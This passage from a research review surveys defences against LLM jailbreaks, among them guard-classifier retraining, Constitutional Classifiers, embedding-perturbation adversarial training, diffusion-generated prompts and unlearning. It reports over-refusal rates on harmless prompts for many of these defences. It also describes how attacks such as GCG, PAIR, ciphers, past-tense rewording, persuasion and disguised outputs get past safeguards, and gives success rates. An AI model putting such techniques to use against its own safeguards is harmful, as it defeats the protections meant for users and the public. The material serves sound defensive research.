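| Qwen2.5 72B | 89% | 68% | 13% | 45 |

GPT-4o responded safely to about 96% of the related questions, but almost nine in ten of the originals had at least one related question that drew an unsafe answer. The first column exaggerates the problem if the automatic judge makes mistakes. A judge that wrongly flagged 0.2% of safe answers would find at least one false success for about 86% of the originals. However, that error rate would add only about two successes per original, far fewer than the averages in the last column.

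Simple paraphrases of the original questions succeeded less often on GPT-4o, about 22 times in 1,000, so refusal training seems to work somewhat better against rewordings of a known question than against different questions on the same subject.

Addepalli and colleagues suggest adding the successful questions to safety training, but they did not retrain any model. It is hard to predict how well that would work, because these failures are scattered among safe answers to very similar questions. Past-tense attacks, by contrast, share a feature that a model can learn from a few hundred examples.

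### Expanding one attack into a thousand

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, propose that developers watch for new jailbreaks after release and train against each one quickly. Their best method retrains a guard classifier, a separate model that checks each prompt before the chatbot answers it:

1. Collect at least one successful attack from each new strategy.
2. Have a language model summarise the strategy and apply it to other harmful requests, making 1,000 attempts per strategy.
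3. Fine-tune the guard on the observed attacks, the generated variants and an equal number of harmless prompts.
4. Adjust the guard's threshold so that the system refuses the same share of prompts as before.

The tests used six attack strategies, including PAIR, ciphers, multi-message attacks and prompts that hide a request inside a writing task. The guard, Llama Guard 2, protected GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B in turn. The test attacks used different harmful requests from the observed attacks.

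After the guard trained on one observed attack per strategy and variants of that attack, attack success fell by 99.6% for the same strategies and by 93.6% for modified versions held out of training. Peng and colleagues also tried up to 25 observed attacks per strategy. Most defences improved with more examples, but this guard had almost no room to improve on the strategies it had seen.

Using more variants greatly reduced attack success. Average success across both kinds of test was 12% with one observed attack per strategy and no variants, and about 1.3% with 1,000 attempts at variants per strategy. Peng and colleagues repeated examples in the smaller sets until all the sets were the same size, so the improvement came from more varied examples and not from longer training.

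The published reductions also allow a rough estimate of how much the observed attacks helped without variants. If both kinds of test attack started with similar success rates, the starting average was a little under 40%, and repeating a handful of observed prompts would have stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that had previously worked.

The quality of the variants mattered less. Peng and colleagues compared models with between 8 billion and 405 billion parameters as writers of the variants. Switching from the weakest model to the strongest lowered attack success by about 40%, though the improvement wasn't steady. Other defences gained little from a better model.

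Some variants were poor training material. One was supposed to ask for a bomb but asked how to build a community warning signal from household materials. It was labelled as an attack in the training set, which could teach the guard to block harmless requests. Peng and colleagues say that many variants didn't preserve the original request, so checking them before training might help.

Over-refusal barely rose on WildChat conversations. But the harmless training prompts also came from WildChat, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that fitting the guard to that dataset may explain part of the good result. They used a version filtered for inappropriate content, which probably contains few harmless prompts that look harmful, the kind that Gupta and colleagues' models wrongly refused most often.

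### How new the held-out attacks were

Each held-out attack modified a strategy from the guard's training. The cipher attacks used a different code, for example, and the writing tasks were to write a paragraph instead of a table or a program. Others added misspellings, an extra instruction or more examples. The multi-message attacks arguably changed most, because the held-out versions also encoded the user's messages, but the guard had already trained on a different kind of encoded prompt.

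The 93.6% reduction is therefore good evidence of protection against someone who modifies a known attack, as real attackers often do, but weak evidence about unseen families. Even modest changes defeated some of the other defences more often than they defeated the retrained guard. One of these defences searched for text patterns written to match the observed attacks. After one example of each original strategy, it cut those strategies' success more than fifteenfold, but it lost much more of its protection than the retrained guard did when the strategies changed.

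Training on one observed attack and its variants stopped nearly all further attacks of the same strategy, so a developer who can collect 25 attacks would probably gain more from 25 different strategies than from 25 examples of one. The experiment supports this only for defending against the collected strategies. Every guard trained on all the strategies that worked against its chatbot, so the results don't show whether training on six strategies protects against a seventh better than training on one.

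To find out, researchers could train one guard on six observed attacks from a single strategy and another on one attack from each of six strategies, then test both on attacks from a seventh strategy.

The method also assumes that a developer can spot the first attack by identifying harmful answers after the model has given them. Monitoring might do this, much as active selection found rare content for OpenAI's moderation classifier. But detection would come too late when a single answer can cause serious harm, and Peng and colleagues say that rapid response alone may be inadequate in such cases.

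### Generated attacks in Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on a wide range of generated attacks before release. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. In preliminary experiments, they fine-tuned a language model not to misbehave on successful red-team attacks, but the improvement did not reliably transfer between settings, such as from text to code. They therefore trained separate classifiers to check the chatbot's inputs and outputs.

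The training data starts with a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content the classifiers should allow or block. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for each category. Software then translates and paraphrases them, rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, and combines these changes. For some versions, a language model also reads descriptions of known techniques and writes new attacks.

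These newly written attacks did not always help. Sharma and colleagues found that the attacks improved a prototype covering several kinds of weapon, but left them out of a later system for chemical weapons because the accompanying "harmless" examples were too close to forbidden content and made the training data noisier. Including the other generated harmless examples improved the later system's robustness by more than 40%. The harmless half of WildJailbreak similarly made a model better at resisting DAN.

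Sharma and colleagues also varied the number of transformations, such as translations and jailbreak styles, while keeping the training text at a quarter of the full amount. They measured the share of attacks each classifier caught at a fixed false-alarm rate. The test included 5,681 attacks built from techniques and transformations absent from training. Classifiers trained with more transformations generally caught more attacks. This is the most direct evidence here that breadth helps, because neither extra text nor extra caution explains the gain. However, the paper reports the results only as curves and doesn't identify the transformations in each run, so a few especially useful ones could account for much of the improvement.

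The input classifier's results are the relevant ones for unseen families. The held-out attacks were not necessarily new to the output classifier, because an unfamiliar prompt can still produce a familiar kind of harmful answer. The output classifier did better on the held-out attacks than on the familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues suggest that some of the unusual prompts made the chatbot's answers worse and therefore more suspicious.

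In an automated test of the chemical-weapons system, the classifiers reduced attack success from 86% to 4.4%. Sharma and colleagues had used their collection of test attacks to set the classifiers' thresholds, which may have made the result slightly too favourable. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The classifiers affected legitimate chemistry questions more, blocking an additional 3.4% of users' harmless chemistry conversations and 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

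### What people found afterwards

The results against human attackers look worse than those from the automated test. In more than 3,000 hours of red teaming, nobody found a universal jailbreak for the prototype, which in this program meant a single method that drew detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. According to Anthropic's announcement of the system (2025), the company also invited the public to attack a version that guarded against chemical-weapons questions. Not counting people who answered none of the eight questions, 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did over the next two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

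Anthropic didn't update the classifiers during that week, so the event didn't test rapid response. Participants also had an automatic grader that told them when an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would lack. Even so, the result shows that a 4.4% success rate on a fixed set of attacks is a poor predictor of whether people who keep trying will succeed.

Later testing found two kinds of attack that the original design handled badly. One scattered a harmful request across a longer text. The other disguised the chatbot's answer, sometimes so thoroughly that it made sense only alongside the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues responded with an "exchange classifier" that checks each part of an answer together with the prompt. They used the existing input classifier for this, without training it specifically on the new attacks.

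An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. The table shows how many of these vulnerabilities red-teamers found in each system.

| System | Vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Rate per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 |
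| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 |

The final version flagged 0.05% of real traffic, so it didn't achieve its low rate by blocking large numbers of harmless requests. But the counts are small. If the first and last systems were equally vulnerable and each query had the same chance of success, a split at least this favourable to the last one would occur about one time in seven. The campaigns also differed in their questions and rewards. Experts working outside the bounty program did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and considerable effort.

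The redesign suggests that new examples can't fix every weakness, because an output-only classifier may never learn to recognise a disguised answer if the same words would be harmless after a different prompt. More data from the same source can also stop helping. The final version includes a small classifier that reads the chatbot's internal activity, and training it on more than about a quarter of the available synthetic data did not improve it. Cunningham and colleagues tested that classifier on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not in the training data. They recommend regular human red teaming because developers who rely only on synthetic tests can fit their defences to a limited set of cases.

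## Sampling the space of prompts instead of a fixed set

Human red teams and attack generators produce a finite list of prompts, and a model can overfit to that list. Some researchers have instead tried to cover whole regions of possible prompts, either by altering the numbers that represent a prompt inside the model or by sampling new prompts from a generator that can work backwards from a harmful response.

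### Perturbing a prompt's embeddings

A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. GCG has to replace whole tokens and test many candidates, but someone with access to the embeddings can change the numbers directly by following the gradient, as PGD does with pixels. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, used this to make adversarial training cheaper. Their attacker adds a change $\delta_i$ to each token's embedding, with a limit on its size of 5% to 10% of the average embedding. Each step of the attack is

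$$\delta^{(t+1)}=\delta^{(t)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_\delta\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta^{(t)}),$$

where $x+\delta$ is the altered prompt and $\alpha$ is the step size. This makes the harmful response $y$ more probable, and ten steps complete the attack. The altered embeddings usually correspond to no real tokens, so nobody could type the resulting prompt.

Continuous adversarial training, or CAT, then adjusts the model to lower

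$$L_{\text{adv}}=\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)-\log p_\theta(\bar{y}\mid x+\delta),$$

which makes the harmful response less probable and the refusal $\bar{y}$ more probable under attack. A separate term trains the model on ordinary conversations so that it doesn't refuse everything.

R2D2, the earlier method based on GCG suffixes, needs 2,570 passes through the model to make one attack, while CAT needs 20. Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that R2D2 takes at least 299 times as much computation as CAT over a whole training run.

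The protection extended to some written attacks. On Zephyr 7B, PAIR succeeded 10% of the time after CAT and 40% after R2D2, but PAIR remained highly successful against two of the other models trained with CAT. Xhonneux and colleagues also trained a Gemma model on the same requests and responses without perturbing the embeddings, using CAPO, a variant of their method that needs no ordinary conversations. The model became no more robust, so the perturbations were essential.

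Fu and Wang offer a theoretical explanation using a linear transformer that does regression, much like the one in the proof about suffix lengths. Their upper bound on its error under prompt attacks falls as the embedding perturbations used in training grow.

The perturbations stay near the original request, so a developer still has to choose which requests to start from. Most of the training requests were commands, such as "Give instructions". Xhonneux and colleagues found that their models and R2D2 tended to refuse commands and accept polite questions, whether or not the request was harmful. R2D2 refused to tell a story when ordered to, but explained how to build a bomb when the request began "Could you please". The past-tense jailbreak exploits a similar gap in the phrasings covered by training.

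### Giving harder examples more weight

CAT gives every training request equal weight. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, changed the weights and kept everything else the same. Their method, WARDEN, minimises the worst average loss that any modest reweighting of the examples could produce. In practice, example $i$ receives the weight

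$$w_i=\frac{e^{L_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{L_j/\tau}},$$

where $L_i$ is its loss under attack and $\tau$ controls how strongly the method favours hard examples. If three examples have losses of 1, 2 and 3, their weights are 9%, 24% and 67% when $\tau=1$, and 30%, 33% and 37% when $\tau=10$. The method adjusts $\tau$ during training.

This is a softer form of hardest-first selection. Equal weighting is a reasonable control because both versions use the same requests. On Mistral 7B, the average attack success rate across direct requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG fell from 44.1% to 20.6% when the researchers added WARDEN to CAPO, and from 10.0% to about 5.7% when they added it to CAT. The tests used only 40 harmful requests, and the researchers tuned the weighting for each model but left the other settings unchanged, which may have favoured WARDEN.

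Emphasising hard examples sometimes increased over-refusal, as it did in Gupta and colleagues' experiments. One version of WARDEN stopped every attack on Llama 3 8B, but the model then properly handled only 65% of 40 simple harmless requests. Another version reduced average attack success from 6.3% to 4.5% with little loss of usefulness.

### Starting from a written attack

MixAT moves the starting point of the perturbation. In *MixAT* (2025), Dékány, Balauca and colleagues first have a language model rewrite a harmful request using one of 40 persuasion techniques, then perturb the embeddings of the rewritten prompt. If $\mathcal{R}(x)$ is the set of possible rewrites of request $x$ and $r$ limits the size of the perturbation, the attacker can reach

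$$\mathcal{N}(x)=\{x'+\delta:\;x'\in\mathcal{R}(x),\;\|\delta\|_2\le r\}.$$

Half the training batches start from rewritten requests and half from plain ones. The rewrites use randomly chosen techniques, so the method relies on variety rather than a ranking.

The table shows results for Llama 3 8B. PAP is the persuasion attack used to write the training prompts. The "any attack" column gives the share of 40 harmful requests for which at least one of seven kinds of attack succeeded. The last column gives the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that the model answered.

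| Training | PAP | PAIR | GCG | Any attack | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 67.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| CAT | 30.0% | 70.0% | 7.5% | 82.5% | 48.4% |
| Persuasive prompts only | 2.5% | 22.5% | 52.5% | 70.0% | 84.4% |
| Both, in separate batches | 10.0% | 25.0% | 20.0% | 37.5% | 32.8% |
| MixAT | 0.0% | 2.5% | 22.5% | 25.0% | 40.0% |
| MixAT with some GCG suffixes | 0.0% | 7.5% | 2.5% | 15.0% | 47.6% |

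CAT gave no protection against PAIR, and training on persuasive prompts gave none against GCG. MixAT protected against both and did better overall than using the two kinds of training in separate batches. This suggests that perturbing the written attacks helps, although the difference between 37.5% and 25.0% is 5 of the 40 requests.

GCG is the better test of an unseen attack family, because PAIR also writes persuasive, readable prompts. MixAT cut GCG's success rate by about half, but CAT alone cut it further, to 7.5%. Adding a small share of GCG suffixes to MixAT's training data lowered the rate to 2.5%, but increased training time from 1 hour 40 minutes to 12 hours 50 minutes.

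Over-refusal complicates the comparison with CAT. On Llama, MixAT answered eight percentage points fewer harmless prompts than CAT. On Zephyr, MixAT did better on both over-refusal and robustness. It answered 74.0% of harmless prompts, compared with 50.0% for CAT, and at least one attack succeeded on 15.0% of requests, compared with 67.5% for CAT.

Dékány and colleagues also generated all the attacks against the original model before training began. On Llama, the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded rose from 25.0% to 52.5%. This fixed set was therefore much less useful than attacks generated against the model as it changed during training, which agrees with Wallace and colleagues' results for human-written examples.

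### Working backwards from a harmful response

Hu and colleagues argue that CAT and MixAT search well around each training prompt but start from too few kinds of prompt. Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), uses a diffusion language model to generate more kinds. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it can predict a response from a prompt but can't directly predict a prompt from a response. A diffusion language model learns to fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, so it can take a harmful response and write prompts that might have come before it.

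Hu and colleagues prepared their training data in three steps:

1. Take 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public safety test, each with the opening of a compliant response.
2. Have the diffusion model LLaDA write 1,000 prompts for each response.
3. Try the prompts on the target model and keep the 16 per request that work best, for a total of 1,600.

The target then trains on these prompts with embedding perturbations, as in CAT. The full objective is

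$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{harm}},\;x\sim p_{\text{diff}}(x\mid y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L_{\text{adv}}(x+\delta,y,\bar{y})\Big]+\lambda L_{\text{KL}}.$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_{\text{harm}}$ is the set of harmful responses, $p_{\text{diff}}(x\mid y)$ is the diffusion model's distribution of prompts for response $y$, and $\Delta$ is the set of allowed perturbations. The last term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises changes in the model's behaviour on ordinary conversations. The inner maximum still selects the worst perturbation of each prompt, but the average is now over generated prompts instead of a fixed list.

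The diffusion model samples prompts that make a harmful response a natural continuation, rather than following a list of jailbreak techniques. DAT therefore addresses the kind of failure that Addepalli and colleagues found, where a few ordinary-looking questions among a thousand related ones elicit a harmful answer.

### The risk bound and its assumptions

Hu and colleagues prove that training on generated prompts can stand in for training on real ones if the generator is accurate enough. Let $\ell(x,y)$ be the loss on a prompt and response under the worst allowed perturbation. Let $R_{\text{pop}}$ be the average of this loss over real prompts that lead to harmful responses, and let $R_{\text{diff}}$ be the average when the diffusion model writes the prompts. Then

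$$|R_{\text{pop}}-R_{\text{diff}}|\le 2M\varepsilon.$$

The result assumes that the loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$, and that the real and generated prompts for a harmful response differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in total variation, on average over harmful responses. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of prompts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they share no prompts.

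The proof is short. For one harmful response, let $q(x)$ and $p(x)$ be the probabilities of prompt $x$ among real and generated prompts. The difference between the two average losses is at most

$$\sum_x|\ell(x,y)|\,|q(x)-p(x)|\le M\sum_x|q(x)-p(x)|=2M\,\mathrm{TV}(q,p),$$

and averaging over harmful responses gives the bound.

Suppose a tenth of real prompts are in the past tense, and the generator produces none of these but produces all the others in the right proportions. Then $\varepsilon=0.1$, and the two averages can differ by up to $0.2M$, a tenth of the loss's range. If $\varepsilon=1$, the bound is $2M$, which is the loss's full range and therefore holds for any two sets of prompts.

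Hu and colleagues do not measure $\varepsilon$, which would be very hard to do. It could be close to 1, because small differences in word choice accumulate over a long prompt. The assumption about $M$ is also doubtful in practice. A log-probability has no lower limit, so the loss is bounded only if the developer clips it. Hu and colleagues removed CAT's loss cut-offs because the models became more robust without them.

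The theorem also assumes that prompts are drawn directly from the diffusion model, whereas DAT trains on the best 16 of every 1,000. That selection may move the training set closer to real jailbreaks or further from them.

Even a very small $\varepsilon$ would limit only the average loss. A technique used in one in a thousand real prompts barely affects the average, but an attacker who discovers it can use it every time.

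### DAT against familiar and unfamiliar attacks

The table shows Hu and colleagues' main results for Llama 3 8B on 100 harmful requests from a different collection. "Random changes" means up to 1,000 versions of a prompt with scrambled words, altered capital letters and similar noise. "Diffusion prompts" means 1,024 prompts written by a diffusion model. Either attack succeeds if any of its prompts works. The "any attack" column also counts direct requests repeated 1,000 times.

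| Training | GCG | PAIR | Random changes | Diffusion prompts | Any attack | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

At least one attack succeeded on 36% of the requests after DAT, compared with 77% after MixAT and 88% after CAT. The three models answered almost the same share of XSTest's harmless prompts, so greater caution doesn't explain the improvement. (These XSTest scores aren't comparable with those in the MixAT table. The same untrained Llama model answered 98% of the harmless prompts there and 66% here.)

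Almost all of the gain came from the diffusion prompts, which come from the same kind of generator as DAT's training data. Together, the other four attacks broke 8% to 18% of requests after DAT, 13% to 17% after CAT, and 4% to 10% after MixAT, depending on how much their successes overlapped. On Llama, then, DAT offered no clear advantage against attacks from other sources. GCG broke 8% of requests after DAT and 4% after CAT, though with 100 requests that difference could easily be due to chance.

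The results were more encouraging on Qwen2.5 14B, where at least one attack succeeded on 18% of requests after DAT, 75% after MixAT and 93% after CAT. PAIR succeeded on 0% of requests after DAT and 14% after CAT, and random changes succeeded on 2% and 11%. But the DAT model answered 46.4% of harmless prompts, compared with 54.4% for the CAT model, and DAT's training attacks used twice as many steps. DAT's advantage in robustness therefore doesn't come only from the diffusion prompts.

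Diffusion prompts are still a serious test for models trained in other ways, because they are readable, varied, and often work on several models. But only a small share of them need to succeed to produce CAT's 88%. If every prompt were equally likely to work on every request, a success rate of one in 480 would be enough, and DAT's 32% would correspond to about one in 2,700.

Training on diffusion prompts without perturbations left the model vulnerable to attacks based on random changes, which succeeded on 88% of requests. CAT stopped all of these attacks but did little against diffusion prompts. Varied wording and embedding perturbations therefore seem to protect against different attacks, so a developer who selects a broad set of written attacks would probably still benefit from perturbing them.

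### The best sixteen prompts and the worst sixteen

In the first of two experiments on the choice of prompts, Hu and colleagues increased the number of different prompts per harmful request from 1 to 16. The success rate of diffusion prompts fell from 54% to 22%, while the share of harmless prompts answered stayed at around 40%. They trained all their models for the same number of updates, so the improvement probably came from the variety of prompts rather than longer training.

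This also suggests that robustness depends on more than the hardness of the training prompts. The single prompt was apparently among the most effective of the thousand, so adding 15 more would have lowered the average hardness or left it unchanged, yet the model became much more robust.

The second experiment compared training on the 16 most effective prompts for each request with training on the 16 least effective. When the two models answered harmless prompts at the same rate, the one trained on the most effective prompts resisted diffusion prompts on 78% of requests, compared with 39% for the other. Training on one effective prompt per request gave 46%, which was still better than training on 16 ineffective ones. If each test used 100 requests, the 39-point difference is about six standard errors, so sampling error in the test can't explain it.

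Hu and colleagues do not report training a model on 16 randomly chosen prompts, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from choosing the best prompts and how much from avoiding the worst. The least effective prompts failed even on the undefended model. Many may have been badly written or unrelated to the harmful response, since the diffusion model's output varies in quality. Gupta and colleagues discarded prompts that never worked before comparing hard prompts with random ones. A similar comparison here would draw 16 prompts at random from the diffusion prompts that had worked at least once.

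Training on 16 prompts chosen purely at random would also be informative, because the theorem describes that version of DAT. If it worked nearly as well as training on the best 16, a developer could avoid running and judging 100,000 prompts to find 1,600.

Both experiments used test attacks from the same kind of generator as the training prompts. They are good evidence that variety and effectiveness matter for attacks of that kind, but they don't show whether choosing training prompts the same way would help against role-play or translation attacks.

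### Making the harmful answer improbable

Other defences use no jailbreaks in training at all. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, start from the observation that jailbreaks for the same request look very different but lead to similar answers. A role-play and an optimised suffix may both draw the same instructions for a bomb. If training makes those instructions improbable, the developer may not need to anticipate the prompt. This approach is called unlearning, and one way to do it is to minimise

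$$-\log\sigma\Big(-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big),$$

where $y$ is a harmful response, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, $\beta$ sets the strength of the effect and $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the response becomes less probable than it was originally. The pressure weakens once the probability is very low, which helps prevent the training from damaging the rest of the model.

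Zhang and colleagues trained models on 1,000 harmless conversations and 100 plain harmful requests, each request paired with a refusal and a harmful response. They then tested the models on 100 different harmful requests with several kinds of jailbreak. The table shows attack success on Llama 3.1 8B, and its last column shows refusals of XSTest's harmless prompts. Safe Unlearning combines the loss above with ordinary training on refusals. Circuit breakers change the model's internal representation of harmful responses so that it no longer resembles the original.

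| Training | Ten written jailbreaks | AutoDAN | GCG | PAIR | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless conversations only | 67.8% | 91% | 73% | 80% | 4.0% |
| Refusals | 54.3% | 78% | 68% | 69% | 4.4% |
| Safe Unlearning | 0.8% | 1% | 4% | 15% | 29.6% |
| Circuit breakers | 3.9% | 4% | 3% | 7% | 5.2% |

None of the jailbreak families or test requests here appeared in training. Learning refusals for 100 plain requests helped only a little. Also using the harmful responses to those requests reduced attack success far more, without any selection of attacks. Few of the selection rules tested on jailbreaks have made as large a difference.

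Safe Unlearning greatly increased over-refusal on Llama, but circuit breakers barely changed it, so over-refusal can't explain the whole effect. On Mistral 7B, Safe Unlearning raised refusals of harmless prompts only from 2.8% to 7.2%, while PAIR's success rate on the new requests fell from 73% to 26%.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on one harmful response affects others because they share steps and phrases. For example, instructions for buying a gun illegally and for smuggling a bomb both mention a false identity. The two kinds of response also lie close together in the model's internal representation. Training mostly preserved knowledge of related harmless subjects. The Llama model gave useful answers to 97 of 100 questions on subjects such as how cash machines work or what a VPN is for.

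The method worked less well when a harmful answer could take many forms. For example, a model can argue for a false historical claim in many ways, so there is no single set of instructions to make unlikely. The method was also less effective against implicit bias and requests whose harmfulness depends on context.

### Simulating jailbreaks inside the model

Some researchers imitate the effect of a jailbreak on the model's internal activity. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, argue that earlier versions of this approach usually push the model towards one fixed harmful response, or simply switch off its tendency to refuse, and so train it against a narrow range of failures. Their method adds several learned vectors $v_1,\dots,v_K$ to an early layer and measures the average change $c_k$ that each one causes in a later layer when the model reads harmful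 requests. It chooses the vectors to maximise

$$\|C\|_*,\qquad C=[c_1,\dots,c_K],$$

where $\|C\|_*$, the nuclear norm, is the sum of the matrix's singular values. This is large when the changes are strong and point in different directions. Two changes of length 1 give a norm of 2 if they are at right angles but only $\sqrt{2}\approx1.41$ if they are identical. The model then trains to refuse harmful requests under all the vectors and to behave as before on harmless ones.

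This selects for variety in the model's behaviour, which may be more useful than variety in subject or wording. Chen and colleagues grouped the model's outputs by meaning and found that their vectors produced a wider range of harmful behaviour than earlier methods. They also report better resistance to jailbreaks without excessive refusal.

*Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) uses simulated jailbreaks to train a separate steering mechanism. The method starts from the model's activations on harmful requests it refuses and searches for directions that would lead the model to comply. It then trains the mechanism to push activations shifted in those directions back towards refusal, while leaving activations on harmless prompts alone. Attack success was mostly below 5% across three models and six jailbreak families that were not used in training.

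These results, like those of *AttentionSwitch*, suggest that a defence can resist many established jailbreaks without seeing any in training. Newer attacks may be harder to stop. Hu and colleagues tested a publicly released Llama 3 8B model with circuit breakers. GCG succeeded on 3% of requests and PAIR on 9%, but random changes succeeded on 56% and diffusion prompts on 92%. Against a model trained with perturbations of its internal activity, random changes succeeded on 0% of requests, but diffusion prompts still succeeded on 94%.
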